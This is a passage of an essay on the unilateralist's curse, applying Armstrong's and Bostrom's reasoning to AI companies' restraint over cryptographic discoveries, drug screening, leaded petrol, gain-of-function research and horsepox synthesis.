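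The day before the companies' announcement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, agreed in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that discoveries should be disclosed carefully, but opposed slowing the research itself. Goldwasser argued that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making them. The security expert Christopher Soghoian similarly told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's argument with approval.

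This is a sound version of the argument that someone else will do it, because it gives a reason why it matters who goes first. If defenders find a weakness before attackers do, they have time to replace the vulnerable system. A pause uses up that head start. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, which would be about two-thirds of a 90-day lead if Chinese laboratories kept working.

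The best reply is that research can help the adversary too. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work. Suppose a head start is worth 1 unit if the findings stay secret, and a theft would do 3 units of harm by giving attackers a method early. Research is then worthwhile only if the chance of theft is below 25%. The two sides could agree that China will eventually find the weaknesses and still disagree about whether to continue, because only one of them thinks the laboratories are secure.

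The pivotal correction adds little to that disagreement, since neither side thinks an American laboratory's restraint would prevent the discovery. It applies much better to publication, where one company's decision could undo the restraint of all the others. There the companies followed the last step of the procedure, which is to consult somebody. This was fairly safe because they could report to a government agency that already keeps secrets, instead of asking every laboratory that might have found the same thing. Their restraint doesn't show that they reasoned from being pivotal, though, because a company simply following the government's wishes would have behaved the same way.

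### When institutions do the work

Armstrong thinks that people rarely need to make the correction themselves, because institutions usually prevent the curse from doing much damage. He doubts that a city would start cooling the planet over the objections of the rest of the world, however cheap it was. Countries deal with shared problems such as pollution through long, tedious negotiations, where they exchange information and learn how others judge the costs and benefits.

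Armstrong gives the example of a researcher whose computer search for malaria drugs turns up a promising molecule, but also signs of possible side effects. Many others are running similar searches, so the researcher might worry about being the most optimistic of them. Armstrong says the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on anyway, because drug development has many later stages for finding dangers.

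For example, suppose a harmful drug would do as much damage as a good one would do good, and later tests catch 95% of harmful drugs. If we ignore the cost of the tests, the researcher should pass the molecule on if it has a 5% chance of being good. Other people can still stop the drug, so the researcher isn't in a unilateralist situation. If all researchers made the pivotal correction at this stage, they would discard many useful drugs for very little gain in safety.

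Armstrong makes a similar point about entrepreneurs. Someone with a business idea that everybody else has ignored should expect to fail, but society benefits when many people try such ideas, because most failures do little harm to anyone else.

Armstrong names three situations in which people can't rely on institutions. One is *tail risk*, a small chance of an extremely bad outcome. Institutions learn from experience, and such disasters are too rare for them to learn much. His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The scientists defended it with the usual internal reviews and reviews by colleagues who shared their priorities, and Armstrong sees no reason to think such reviews can deal with very large risks. With little data, people also have to rely on theoretical models whose results can differ widely, and the more they differ, the worse the curse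 becomes.

Poorly regulated areas are another exception. In the 1920s, no government was equipped to notice the harm from adding lead to petrol, so the designer of leaded petrol should have been much more careful. The same applies today where regulators are corrupt or too close to the industry they oversee.

The last exception is new technology, which governments seldom regulate in advance. Armstrong thinks very large technology companies should be more suspicious of their own first judgment than small firms, because they can reach so many people at once that a popular but harmful product may be impossible to withdraw. A small firm's harmful product is fairly easy to ban later. Armstrong wrote in 2016 that future AI, though not the AI of that time, would belong to all three categories.

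The horsepox synthesis fits these exceptions well. The worst outcome was extremely unlikely but enormous, the technique was new, and *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* notes that the system for screening synthetic DNA orders didn't cover most manufacturers. Passing the decision to existing institutions would have given the team little protection against its own mistakes.

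Bostrom and colleagues recommend following existing laws and customs that would remove the curse if everyone followed them, but they warn that national laws may only create a new unilateralist situation between countries. Under the NSA's proposed rules, several American companies would no longer decide separately what to do with a dangerous discovery, which would weaken the curse among them. But the rules wouldn't bind a laboratory in another country, so the outcome would depend on whichever capable government was most willing to let its researchers publish.
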